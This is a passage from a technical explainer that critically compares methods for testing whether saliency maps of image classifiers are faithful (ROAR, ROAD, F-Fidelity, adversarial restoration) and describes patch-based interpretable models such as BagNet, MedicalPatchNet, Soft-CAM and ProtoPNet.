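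They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. They set this version aside because it separated the methods less well, but its results did not favor the same methods. SmoothGrad-Squared's ranking had destroyed the most information when its top pixels were removed, yet a network trained on only the top 10% of each Food-101 image reached 73.05% accuracy with that ranking and 83.30% with classic SmoothGrad's.

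### A new network can learn from other evidence

ROAR evaluates a map of one network by training another. If the original network recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful map highlights the grass. ROAR then removes the grass from every image and trains a new network, which must learn to recognise the cow itself. If it learns this well, accuracy hardly falls, and the faithful map gets a poor score. A map that highlighted both the cow and the grass would score much better, although it would be wrong about the original network.

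Hama and colleagues object more generally that ROAR concerns the variables that matter for a model's accuracy, not for any specific prediction. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is different from the original. But they argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. They also argue that testing several levels of removal will reveal redundant evidence, because accuracy will fall suddenly once the last copy is gone.

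The second point helps only if the map ranks the redundant copies high. A faithful map of the grass network need not rank the cow above the sky. Hooker and colleagues exclude models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a rule that uses only one of two equivalent features, and say that deep networks are not affected. But a CNN that has learned a shortcut may in effect be such a model.

The first point is also open to doubt, because accuracy can drop for reasons unrelated to the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with a two-pixel image in which only the first pixel determines the label. The network relies on the first pixel half the time and on the second the other half, and an accurate map ranks whichever pixel it used on top. Removing the top-ranked pixel therefore destroys the label information only half the time. If a map always ranks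 the first pixel on top, removing that pixel destroys the information every time, so the map gets a better ROAR score despite containing no information about the network.

Their experiments suggest that the shape of the removed area matters a great deal. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, they compared two removals that use no information from any network:

| Accuracy after retraining | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
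|---|---|---|---|
| Random single pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

Because a network can reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing bird, a map that removes compact areas can easily beat a control that removes random pixels. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects. The shape of the removed area probably doesn't explain all of their success, though. On Birdsnap, removing the top 10% of pixels according to SmoothGrad-Squared (applied to guided backpropagation) cut accuracy from 66.65% to 38.80%, a much larger loss than removing a rectangle of that size seems to cause on CUB-200.

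Song and colleagues also blurred existing maps before running ROAR. This improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring uses neither the image nor the network and so can't add information about either. On its own this is weaker evidence, since blurring may still improve the ranking by averaging out noise. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. Grad-CAM slightly outscored the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their maps.

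### ROAD: the shape of the hole can give away the class

Retraining introduces a further problem, because the new network can learn from the holes. Suppose a task labels each image by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and ROAR cuts it out. The new network can then infer the label from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

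Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what a tester wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask itself. The third is the class information the mask would add to the altered image, and it offsets the second only if the mask is hard to make out. When a single colour fills the holes, the mask is plainly visible, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

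The effect is large. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks, as black-and-white patterns with none of the images' pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Noisy linear imputation makes deleted pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 4 · 0.6/6 + 4 · 0.3/12 = 0.5. When two neighbouring pixels are both missing, each value depends on the other, so the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise recognise a filled pixel as an exact average of its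 neighbours.

ROAD, for "remove and debias", uses this filler on the original network without any retraining. Rong and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with eight variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and checked whether different versions of the test ranked the eight in the same order:

| Rank correlation between the results of | One fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
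|---|---|---|
| Removing the most and the least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Testing with and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Testing with and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now hardly changed the order, they dropped it, which cut the time for evaluating one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

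The filler also changed how the methods ranked. With a fixed colour, classic SmoothGrad ranked last among four versions of integrated gradients when the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least important were. With noisy linear imputation, it ranked first in both cases, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad took the last two places. The dataset differs from those in ROAR, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about ROAR's conclusions on these methods.

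However, tests can agree and still be wrong. When evidence is redundant, as with the two strips of grass, deletion and insertion favour different orders, so perfect agreement between them would be suspicious. Rong and colleagues also say that perfect agreement may not be desirable. ROAD still favours smooth maps, since Song and colleagues' blurring improved 78 of 81 ROAD scores. Averaging neighbours works best for scattered pixels. In a large hole it produces a smooth smear, which is easier to spot and unlike most of the network's training data.

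A more ambitious option is to fill the patch with a realistic guess at what was there. Covert and colleagues argue that removing a feature is consistent with the rules of probability only if one averages the model's output over everything the missing part could have been, given what remains visible. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* moves in this direction by having a model repaint the important pixels, and it filters out changes that lead to unrelated classes.

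Replacing a deleted patch with plausible content solves the problem of unnatural images but changes what the result means. If the left strip of grass is missing from a pasture, nearly every plausible filling is more grass, so the score stays the same. A cow's missing head will usually be replaced with another cow's head. The test then measures only what a patch adds to its surroundings, and a patch can seem unimportant because the filling matches it.

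### F-Fidelity: getting the network used to gaps

Jain and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on images with half of the patches missing at random changed its labels far less often when they masked patches later. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) build a test on the same idea in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune the network on images with random parts missing, up to a fixed share β of each image. Because the holes are random, they carry no information about the class, and the same network can be used to evaluate every explanation method.

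The test then removes only a random portion of the top-ranked pixels, and never more than the network was trained to handle. For example, in an image of 1,000 pixels, β = 0.1 sets the limit at 100. If an explanation marks 400 pixels, removing half of them would exceed that limit, so the test removes 100 of the 400, drawn at random. The score is the average drop in accuracy over such draws.

To check the test, they needed explanations whose order of quality was known. They took maps from SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of each map with random noise, assuming that more noise makes a map worse. Here are the rank correlations between each test's ranking of the maps and their noise levels when the most important pixels are removed first. A perfect test gets −1.

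| Test on a ResNet | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no extra training | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR nearly reversed the correct order of the Grad-CAM maps, ranking the noisiest highest. Zheng and colleagues suspect that information leaked through the masks, and that retraining may also have failed to converge. Leakage would fit this result, because removing the pixels that a Grad-CAM map highlights leaves a compact hole with a recognisable shape, and noise in the map breaks up that shape.

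Most of F-Fidelity's advantage seems to come from removing fewer pixels, since random partial removal without extra training did equally well in two of the three columns. The experiment is also easy, because the test only has to detect noise added to a map. It doesn't show that the test can decide between two methods that are wrong in different ways.

F-Fidelity can also indicate how many pixels an explanation should contain. Marking more pixels raises the score as long as all of them belong to the most influential group, because the test then removes more of that group. Once the test has reached its limit on how many pixels it removes, marking less important pixels lowers the score, because the random sample it removes contains fewer influential ones. Zheng and colleagues prove this for the case where the pixels fall into clear groups of equal influence and the map ranks them correctly,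 but few real maps can be relied on to rank pixels correctly.

### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, don't remove anything. Their method, which appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025, adds or subtracts 1 from every pixel value on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Nobody can see the difference, but the signs come from an adversarial attack, a calculation that looks for the change most damaging to the network's prediction:

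δᵢ = ε · sign(∂L/∂xᵢ), with ε = 1/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1

L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The test starts from the altered image and restores the original pixels in the order the map ranks them. If the probability recovers quickly, the map gets a good score.

The experiments compared 14 methods and two controls, a random map and an edge detector, on five CNN designs and three datasets (ImageNet, pets and chest X-rays). The new test ranked the random map last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations of design and dataset. The ordinary deletion test ranked the random map last in only 2 of the 15, and insertion into a blurred image did so in 12. The new test's curves were also steadier, rising at 97% of the steps, compared with 65% for insertion into a blurred image.

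SmoothGrad came first with an average score of 0.562, and plain gradients second with 0.544. Grad-CAM scored 0.477. This is surprising after ROAR, in which both of the leading methods did no better than chance, but the design of the test goes a long way towards explaining it. For a change this small, the loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ = L(x) + ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

so restoring pixel i undoes a share of the damage equal to ε · |∂L/∂xᵢ|. The fastest way to repair the image is therefore to start with the pixels that have the largest gradients, and a gradient map lists nearly those pixels. Being made from gradients, the test favours gradient maps almost by definition.

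The test also doesn't fully avoid the distribution shift. Nieradzik and colleagues show that the altered image has nearly the same histogram of pixel values as the original. But the alteration is designed to make the network err, so the network doesn't treat the result as an ordinary photograph. The cow and the grass also remain fully visible. The test measures how sensitive the network is to tiny adversarial changes in particular pixels, which can differ a lot from how it would respond if those pixels were removed.

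### Four replacements on breast scans

Few studies hold everything else fixed and vary only the replacement. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did so with breast MRI scans, though their classifier is a vision transformer and not a CNN. Unlike a CNN, a transformer can leave a patch out of its calculations altogether, an option called attention masking. They compared this with filling the patch with extreme black, extreme white or the lowest brightness in the image. The figures are areas under the deletion curve for 116 test scans, where lower is better:

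| Method | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

Gradient attention rollout, a method for transformers that traces how information passes between patches, ranks first when deleted patches are replaced with black, and Grad-CAM ranks first when they are replaced with white or the lowest brightness. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, because they differ by at most 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap in every column.

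The gap to the random order is more informative. Grad-CAM beats the random order by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.008 with black. The black filler was far darker than anything in the scans, so almost any removal ruined the prediction, and even HiResCAM looked no better than chance. A poor filler can hide a real difference between methods without reversing their order. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so these results may not carry over to a stronger classifier.

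### What has to be true for each remedy to work

| Remedy | Network tested | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | A new one for each map and share removed | The new network needs the same evidence as the old one, and the holes don't reveal the class |
| ROAD | The original | Neighbouring pixels predict the missing ones well enough that the network treats the filling as normal |
| Realistic repainting | The original | The filler doesn't put back the evidence that the test was meant to remove |
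| F-Fidelity | The original after further training | The extra training doesn't change what the network relies on, and removing a few pixels is enough to show what matters |
| Adversarial change | The original | Sensitivity to a tiny change shows what the network would do without the pixel |
| Attention masking | The original, if it is a transformer | The network works normally with some patches left out |

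ROAR's assumption is the hardest to accept when checking a particular classifier. It fails when the network relies on a shortcut despite better evidence being available, and finding such shortcuts is often the reason for wanting an explanation. F-Fidelity has a milder form of this risk, since training with random gaps may teach a network that recognises cows by the grass to use the cow as well. ROAD avoids the risk because it does not retrain the network. However, it fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, so it is safest when those pixels are few and scattered. Testing a patch ranking removes whole squares, which neighbouring pixels predict least well.

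## BagNet and MedicalPatchNet: classifiers that add up scores from separate patches

An ordinary CNN combines information from across the image, so replacing one patch can unpredictably change the network's response to the others. A classifier that scores each patch separately and then averages the scores avoids this, because each patch's contribution does not depend on the other patches.

Bag-of-features models, which are older than deep learning, counted how often certain small visual patterns occurred in an image and ignored where they occurred, much as a simple text classifier counts words. The best of them reached a top-5 accuracy of about 75% on ImageNet, meaning the correct class was among the five highest-scoring ones for about 75% of the images. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) gave a modern CNN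 the same structure and called it BagNet.

### A ResNet-50 with a small receptive field

BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace most of the 3 × 3 filters. A 1 × 1 filter adds nothing to the width of the receptive field, so each unit in the last layer depends on a square of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network turns each square into a list of 2,048 numbers, hᵢ, and a linear classifier with weights w turns that list into a logit for each class. The average over all n squares is the logit for the whole image:

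Z = (1/n) · Σᵢ zᵢ, where zᵢ = w · hᵢ

A softmax then turns the logits of the 1,000 classes into probabilities. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages the features before multiplying by the weights, but as in CAM, the order doesn't affect the result. Brendel and Bethge object that CAM's features come from the whole image, which leaves it unclear how a value in the map relates to the pixels beneath it. BagNet has a smaller receptive field, so each value depends only on the pixels in its own square.

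BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with patches of 33×33 pixels and 80.5% with patches of 17×17 pixels. The lower figure is about the level of AlexNet, the CNN that made deep learning popular in 2012. BagNet processes 155 images per second, compared with 570 for a standard ResNet-50, because it shrinks its feature maps less before the last layer.

These accuracies are high for a model that does not use information about how the parts of an object fit together. For example, a picture of five loose wheels would get a higher "bike" score from BagNet than a photograph of a bicycle.

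### Fingers as evidence for a fish

To find out what BagNet had learned, Brendel and Bethge ran it on all of ImageNet's validation images and collected the patches with the highest logits for each class. For the tench, a freshwater fish, many of these patches showed human fingers in front of something greenish. Anglers are often photographed holding their catch, so fingers predict the label well. BagNet recognised book jackets mostly by their text, so it confused them with websites and printed T-shirts. Its evidence for "groom" was the place where a suit meets a neck, which also appears in photographs of many other classes.

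The patches also explain individual mistakes. BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith", and BagNet's highest-scoring patches for that class showed the green edges of sliced cucumber. Those patches raised BagNet's average for "Granny Smith", so they explain its mistake, but it is only a plausible guess that they also caused VGG-16's.

Brendel and Bethge tested how much BagNet's decisions depend on the exact size of the patch logits by setting every logit above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. For some thresholds, BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. Counting the patches whose logits for a class exceed the threshold therefore works nearly as well as adding up the logits. This suggests that the labels usually depend on many patches rather than one or two with extreme values.

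### BagNet's ranking applied to other networks

Brendel and Bethge then used BagNet's maps to choose which parts of a photograph to hide from four ordinary CNNs. They masked the 100 top-ranked squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and recorded the average probability that remained for the network's leading class. For comparison, they ranked the squares with four saliency methods run directly on the network under test. Lower values mean more damage:

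| What ranks the squares | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| LRP (ε rule) | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |

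BagNet's order did more damage in every comparison except DeepLIFT against BagNet-33 on VGG-16. The saliency methods had full access to the network under test, while BagNet's maps used nothing from it.

BagNet's map would stay exactly the same if someone replaced VGG-16's weights with random numbers, so as an explanation of VGG-16 it fails the parameter randomisation test completely. If VGG-16 recognised a cow by the grass while BagNet recognised it by the muzzle, the map would mark the muzzle and would not show that VGG-16 had used the grass. We therefore can't conclude that BagNet explains networks such as VGG-16 better than their own gradients do.

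A better explanation is that the networks rely on the same evidence. All five designs were trained on the same photographs, and much of what distinguishes the classes in them is local, such as fur, eyes or lettering. BagNet locates these features precisely, and the other networks also depend on them. Brendel and Bethge claim only that image parts relevant to BagNet are "similarly relevant" to the others.

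A map with no information about the network predicted the effect of masking better than saliency maps computed from the network itself. So a good masking score can't establish that a map describes a particular network, since a map of a different network can score higher. The comparison left out Grad-CAM and RISE, which might have narrowed the gap.

Masks placed using BagNet-17's map impaired all four networks the most, even though BagNet-33 is the better classifier. This is probably because BagNet-33 spreads the evidence from each 33×33-pixel patch over an area about 17 times as large as an 8×8-pixel mask, which makes its map less precise.

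The four networks also differ in how closely they resemble a sum over patches. If δᵢ is a change to one part of an image x, a purely additive classifier satisfies

Z(x) − Z(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [Z(x) − Z(x + δᵢ)]

so the joint effect of several changes equals the sum of their separate effects. Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid and masked every second patch in every second row, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, the two sides of the equation correlated well once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions. VGG-16 also tolerated scrambling. On images that kept their local textures but lost their overall shapes, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

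Occlusion maps measure the effect of masking one patch at a time. Adding up these effects should predict the effect of masking several distant patches together fairly well for VGG-16, and less well for a ResNet-152. However, a high correlation between the joint effect and the sum doesn't mean they are equal, because the joint effect could consistently be half the sum.

### Sixty-four patches of a chest X-ray

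*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) uses patches that don't overlap, unlike BagNet's, so each pixel affects the score of only one patch. It divides a chest X-ray of 512 × 512 pixels into an 8 × 8 grid and runs the same CNN, an EfficientNetV2-S, on each of the 64 patches. The CNN gives each patch a logit for each of 14 labels, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. The network averages the 64 logits for each label and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to the average, z. This gives each label its own probability, so the network can report several findings for one X-ray.

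MedicalPatchNet was trained on 223,414 X-rays and compared with the same CNN run on whole images. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with a given finding gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. On ten findings for which radiologists had outlined the affected areas, MedicalPatchNet had an AUROC of 0.907 and the whole-image CNN 0.908. On all 14 labels, the AUROCs were 0.902 and 0.911.

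On pneumonia, the loss was larger than the averages suggest, with MedicalPatchNet's AUROC at 0.815 for 64-pixel patches and 0.906 for 256-pixel patches. On everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC, its AUROC after 30 rounds of training was 0.959, compared with 0.974 for the standard network. That gap was only slightly larger than the average gap on X-rays, but MedicalPatchNet detected 64.0% of the objects present, while the standard network detected 81.4%.

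Some diagnoses depend on signs in different places. Lung congestion, for example, often shows as an enlarged heart together with cloudy areas on both sides. Averaging patch scores adds up the evidence for these signs whether or not they occur together, so one very strong sign can have the same effect as two moderate ones.

### What the hit rate measures

Wienholt and colleagues compared the maps by hit rate, the share of cases in which a map's highest point falls inside the area a radiologist outlined. The average hit rate was 0.485 for MedicalPatchNet's patch logits, 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the standard network and 0.814 for a human radiologist.

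As Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge, the hit rate measures agreement with radiologists, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a network recognised fractures only by a marker printed on the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight the marker and never score a hit, while a map that highlighted bones at random sometimes would.

The two hit rates also describe different networks. MedicalPatchNet's patches explain its own predictions, while Grad-CAM explains those of an EfficientNet that processes the whole X-ray and may well use different tissue. The hit rates could therefore differ this much even if both explanations were perfect.

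The advantage is also inconsistent. Intersection over union is the overlap between the map and the outlined area, divided by the total area the two cover. MedicalPatchNet scores higher than Grad-CAM when false alarms and missed findings are included (0.069 for its best version against 0.052), but lower when only correctly detected findings are included (0.168 against 0.227).

The best version multiplies all the patch logits by the predicted probability of the finding. It raises the hit rate for an enlarged heart from 0.269 to 0.464 and lowers the rate for tubes and other devices from 0.668 to 0.409. Multiplying a whole map by a positive number can't move its highest point, so these changes must come from another step, perhaps averaging the maps of slightly shifted copies of the X-ray.

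The location where MedicalPatchNet's evidence tends to lie is more useful for judging the network. Averaged over the test set, the patches with the largest positive or negative logits formed the shape of the lungs, and patches at the margins mattered much less. In one X-ray that the network wrongly labelled as a collapsed lung, its map traced a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. Grad-CAM and two related methods, applied to the standard network, also highlighted the tube, but only MedicalPatchNet's design guarantees that the marked patches raised the score.

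### Why the ranking is exact

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose a tester replaces patch i with a fixed patch, for instance a black one, and the network gives that filler a logit of z₀. The other 63 logits don't change, so the logit of the image changes by

(z₀ − zᵢ)/64

If the tester replaces a set S of k patches, the new logit is

Z_S = Z + (1/64) · (k·z₀ − Σ zᵢ), summed over the patches in S

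For a given k, only the last sum depends on which patches are in S, and the logit is lowest when S contains the k patches with the largest zᵢ. Deleting patches in descending order of zᵢ therefore gives the lowest possible logit at every step. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so the same order also gives the lowest possible probability.

Take an image of four patches with the logits 4, 1, 0 and −1, and a filler with z₀ = 0. The image's logit is (4 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1. With steps of ¼, deletion gives these results:

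| Order of deletion | Logit after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −0.25, −0.25, 0 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 1, 4 | 1, 1.25, 1.25, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the logit rises again at the last step because the patch with −1 was evidence against the class.

The same order is also best for insertion. If we start from an image made entirely of filler and add the patches in the order 4, 1, 0, −1, the logits are 0, 1, 1.25, 1.25 and 1, the highest possible at each step. With the two strips of grass, deletion and insertion required different orders because either strip was enough. MedicalPatchNet can't compute "a or b" across two patches. Removing one strip lowers its logit by the same amount whether or not the other is there, so the same ranking is best for both deletion and insertion.

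The choice of filler also matters much less than it does for an ordinary CNN. If black patches have a logit of 2 instead of 0, replacing the patch with a logit of 1 *raises* the image's logit by 0.25. The best ranking is still the same for black, grey and white filler, as long as the tester uses the same filler everywhere.

Blurring doesn't meet that condition, because it gives each patch its own replacement. Suppose blurring lowers the first patch's logit from 4 to 3.5 and the second's from 1 to −1. Blurring the first patch then lowers the image's logit by 0.125, and blurring the second lowers it by 0.5, so a test that uses blurring would rank the second patch higher. Filling a patch from its neighbours, as ROAD does, can have the same effect. The patch logits would still be correct contributions to the original score, but they don't predict how much the score falls when each patch is blurred.

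### Where the exactness ends

When patches overlap, a patch's logit no longer gives the effect of masking that patch, although the logits still add up exactly to the image's score. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues trained a BagNet to detect eye damage from diabetes. Its patches are 33 pixels wide and start every 8 pixels. Away from the image's borders, masking one patch therefore also changes the 80 others that overlap it, and the edges of the mask may count as evidence in some of them. This may partly explain BagNet's mixed result in *FunnyBirds* (2023), a benchmark of synthetic birds with removable parts. BagNet had the best overall score but, like every other method, was weak at conveying how much each part mattered.

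The overlap does not necessarily make the maps less useful in a clinic. In the study by Djoumessi and colleagues, 96% of the regions that the network marked contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had annotated. With the network's help, six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, spent about 25% less time on screening.

Smoothing makes MedicalPatchNet's maps inexact. To make the maps less blocky, Wienholt and colleagues can shift the X-ray by a few pixels at a time, compute a new map for each shift and average the maps. Each shift divides the X-ray into different patches and slightly changes the score, so the smoothed map no longer adds up to the original X-ray's score.

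A softmax causes a different problem, because the probability of each class also depends on the logits of the other classes. For example, suppose an image has two patches and the classifier has two classes. Patch A has a logit of 4 for both "cow" and "horse", and patch B has 2 for "cow" and −2 for "horse". The averages are 3 and 1, so the probability of "cow" is 0.88. Replacing A with a filler that scores 0 for both classes leaves the probability at 0.88, since both averages fall by 2. Replacing B instead lowers it to 0.50. A ranking by the "cow" logit puts A first, which matches A's larger effect on the average logit, but only replacing B changes the probability.

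With two classes, ranking patches by the difference between the two class logits also ranks them by their effect on the probability. With more classes, a patch's effect on the probability depends on which other classes score highly elsewhere in the image, so no fixed score for each patch can give an exact ranking. BagNet uses a softmax over 1,000 classes, so it ranks patches by their effect on a class's logit, not on its probability.

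The largest gap in these explanations is that they don't show which features inside a patch produced its score. The patches that raised BagNet's score for "tench" contained both fingers and a greenish background, and the logit doesn't show how much each contributed. MedicalPatchNet runs a deep CNN on every patch, and Wienholt and colleagues say that this part remains a black box. A bias that affects the whole picture, such as the contrast of a particular X-ray machine, would change all 64 logits in much the same way. The map would then be evenly coloured and correct, but it wouldn't show the cause.

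Enlarging the patches makes this worse. If one patch covers the whole X-ray, MedicalPatchNet becomes an ordinary EfficientNet, and its "map" is a single number, the logit. That number is exact but does not show which parts of the X-ray influenced it. The pneumonia results show why a designer might still want larger patches.

### Soft-CAM: exact for cells, not for pixels

*Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) keeps the wide receptive field of a standard CNN and changes only its last layers. It removes the average pooling and replaces the final classifier with 1 × 1 filters, one for each class. Each filter produces a map of evidence for its class, and the average of that map is the class's logit. On three medical datasets, a ResNet-50 modified this way was about as accurate as the original (0.899 for both on retinal photographs, 0.942 against 0.953 on chest X-rays).

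For a ResNet-50, this again swaps the order of averaging and multiplying, so the built-in map has the same formula as an ordinary CAM map. Djoumessi and Berens (2026) confirm this in *TTE-CAM* by moving the weights of a trained ResNet-50 into the new layer without retraining. The accuracy stayed the same, and the map was identical to CAM's. Masking the top ten regions gave the same scores for the built-in map, CAM and Grad-CAM: 0.629 on retinal photographs and 0.953 on chest X-rays (lower is better).

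*TTE-CAM* nevertheless calls post-hoc maps "inherently unfaithful" because they do not drive the output. That can't be right for CAM on this network, because identical maps are equally faithful whether the software computes them before or after the class score.

Soft-CAM's values are exact contributions from the cells of the last feature map, 16 × 16 of them for an image of 512 × 512 pixels. Each cell can draw on a large part of the image, so a tester who masks the pixels beneath one cell may change many others. The calculation for MedicalPatchNet therefore doesn't apply, and how well Soft-CAM's ranking predicts the effect of masking has to be measured. Djoumessi and Berens did this by masking squares of 33 × 33 pixels, most important first. These are the areas under the deletion curve for the first 15 squares on ResNet-50, where lower is better:

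| Method | Retinal photographs | Retinal OCT scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Soft-CAM | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Sparse Soft-CAM | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

Sparse Soft-CAM is trained with a penalty that pushes most values in the map towards zero. It was far ahead on the OCT scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. But on the retinal photographs, both versions of Soft-CAM did worse than all five post-hoc methods, including guided backpropagation, whose maps largely reproduce the input image.

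The comparison doesn't show which maps are more faithful, because each post-hoc method explained the original network while Soft-CAM explained its own retrained one. In *TTE-CAM*, Grad-CAM and the built-in map had equal masking scores on a ResNet-50 with the same weights, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.79 on retinal photographs most likely reflects a difference between two trained networks. The 0.57 on OCT scans may also reflect such a difference. The penalty may have trained the network to rely on fewer squares, and its confidence would then fall sooner when those squares were removed.

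## ProtoPNet: classifiers that compare patches with learned examples

BagNet's score for a patch doesn't show what the network recognised in it. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which addresses this by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might label a bird a woodpecker because the bird's head resembles the head of a woodpecker in the training set. ProtoPNet calculates the class score from these comparisons, so researchers usually describe it as interpretable by design.

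### From distances to a class score

For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the calculation has five steps:

1. An ordinary CNN without its final classifier turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. The network compares each cell's list, z, with each prototype, p, a learned list of the same length. The squared distance d² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
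3. It converts the distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 cells.
5. It multiplies each of these similarities by a weight for the class and adds up the results.

Each class has ten prototypes. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, and the last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero.

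Here is a score for "cow" with three prototypes, the starting weights and ε = 0.0001:

| Prototype | Smallest d² | Similarity | Weight for "cow" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's muzzle | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 | 4.61 |
| Cow's horn | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | 2.40 |
| Horse's mane | 1 | 0.69 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Class score | | | | 6.66 |

During training, one penalty pulls at least one cell of every image towards a prototype of the correct class, and another pushes the cells away from the prototypes of other classes. A projection step then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of its class, so that a real photograph can illustrate each prototype. Chen and colleagues prove that confident, correct predictions stay correct if this step moves the prototypes only slightly.

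ProtoPNet classified cropped photographs of the 200 bird species in CUB-200 with 76.1% to 80.2% accuracy, depending on the underlying CNN. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same CNN without prototypes, and slightly more accurate for two VGG networks.

The contributions in the last column are exact, like those of MedicalPatchNet's patches. But you can't use them to predict how masking a patch will change the score, because step 4 takes a maximum. If two strips of grass match a grass prototype equally well, masking one may leave the score unchanged. Unlike MedicalPatchNet, ProtoPNet can therefore represent "a or b".

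### Where the box comes from

ProtoPNet shows which part of the photograph matched by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the image with cubic interpolation, then drawing the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the values. It marks the prototype's own training image in the same way, so both of the regions it presents as alike depend on the enlargement.

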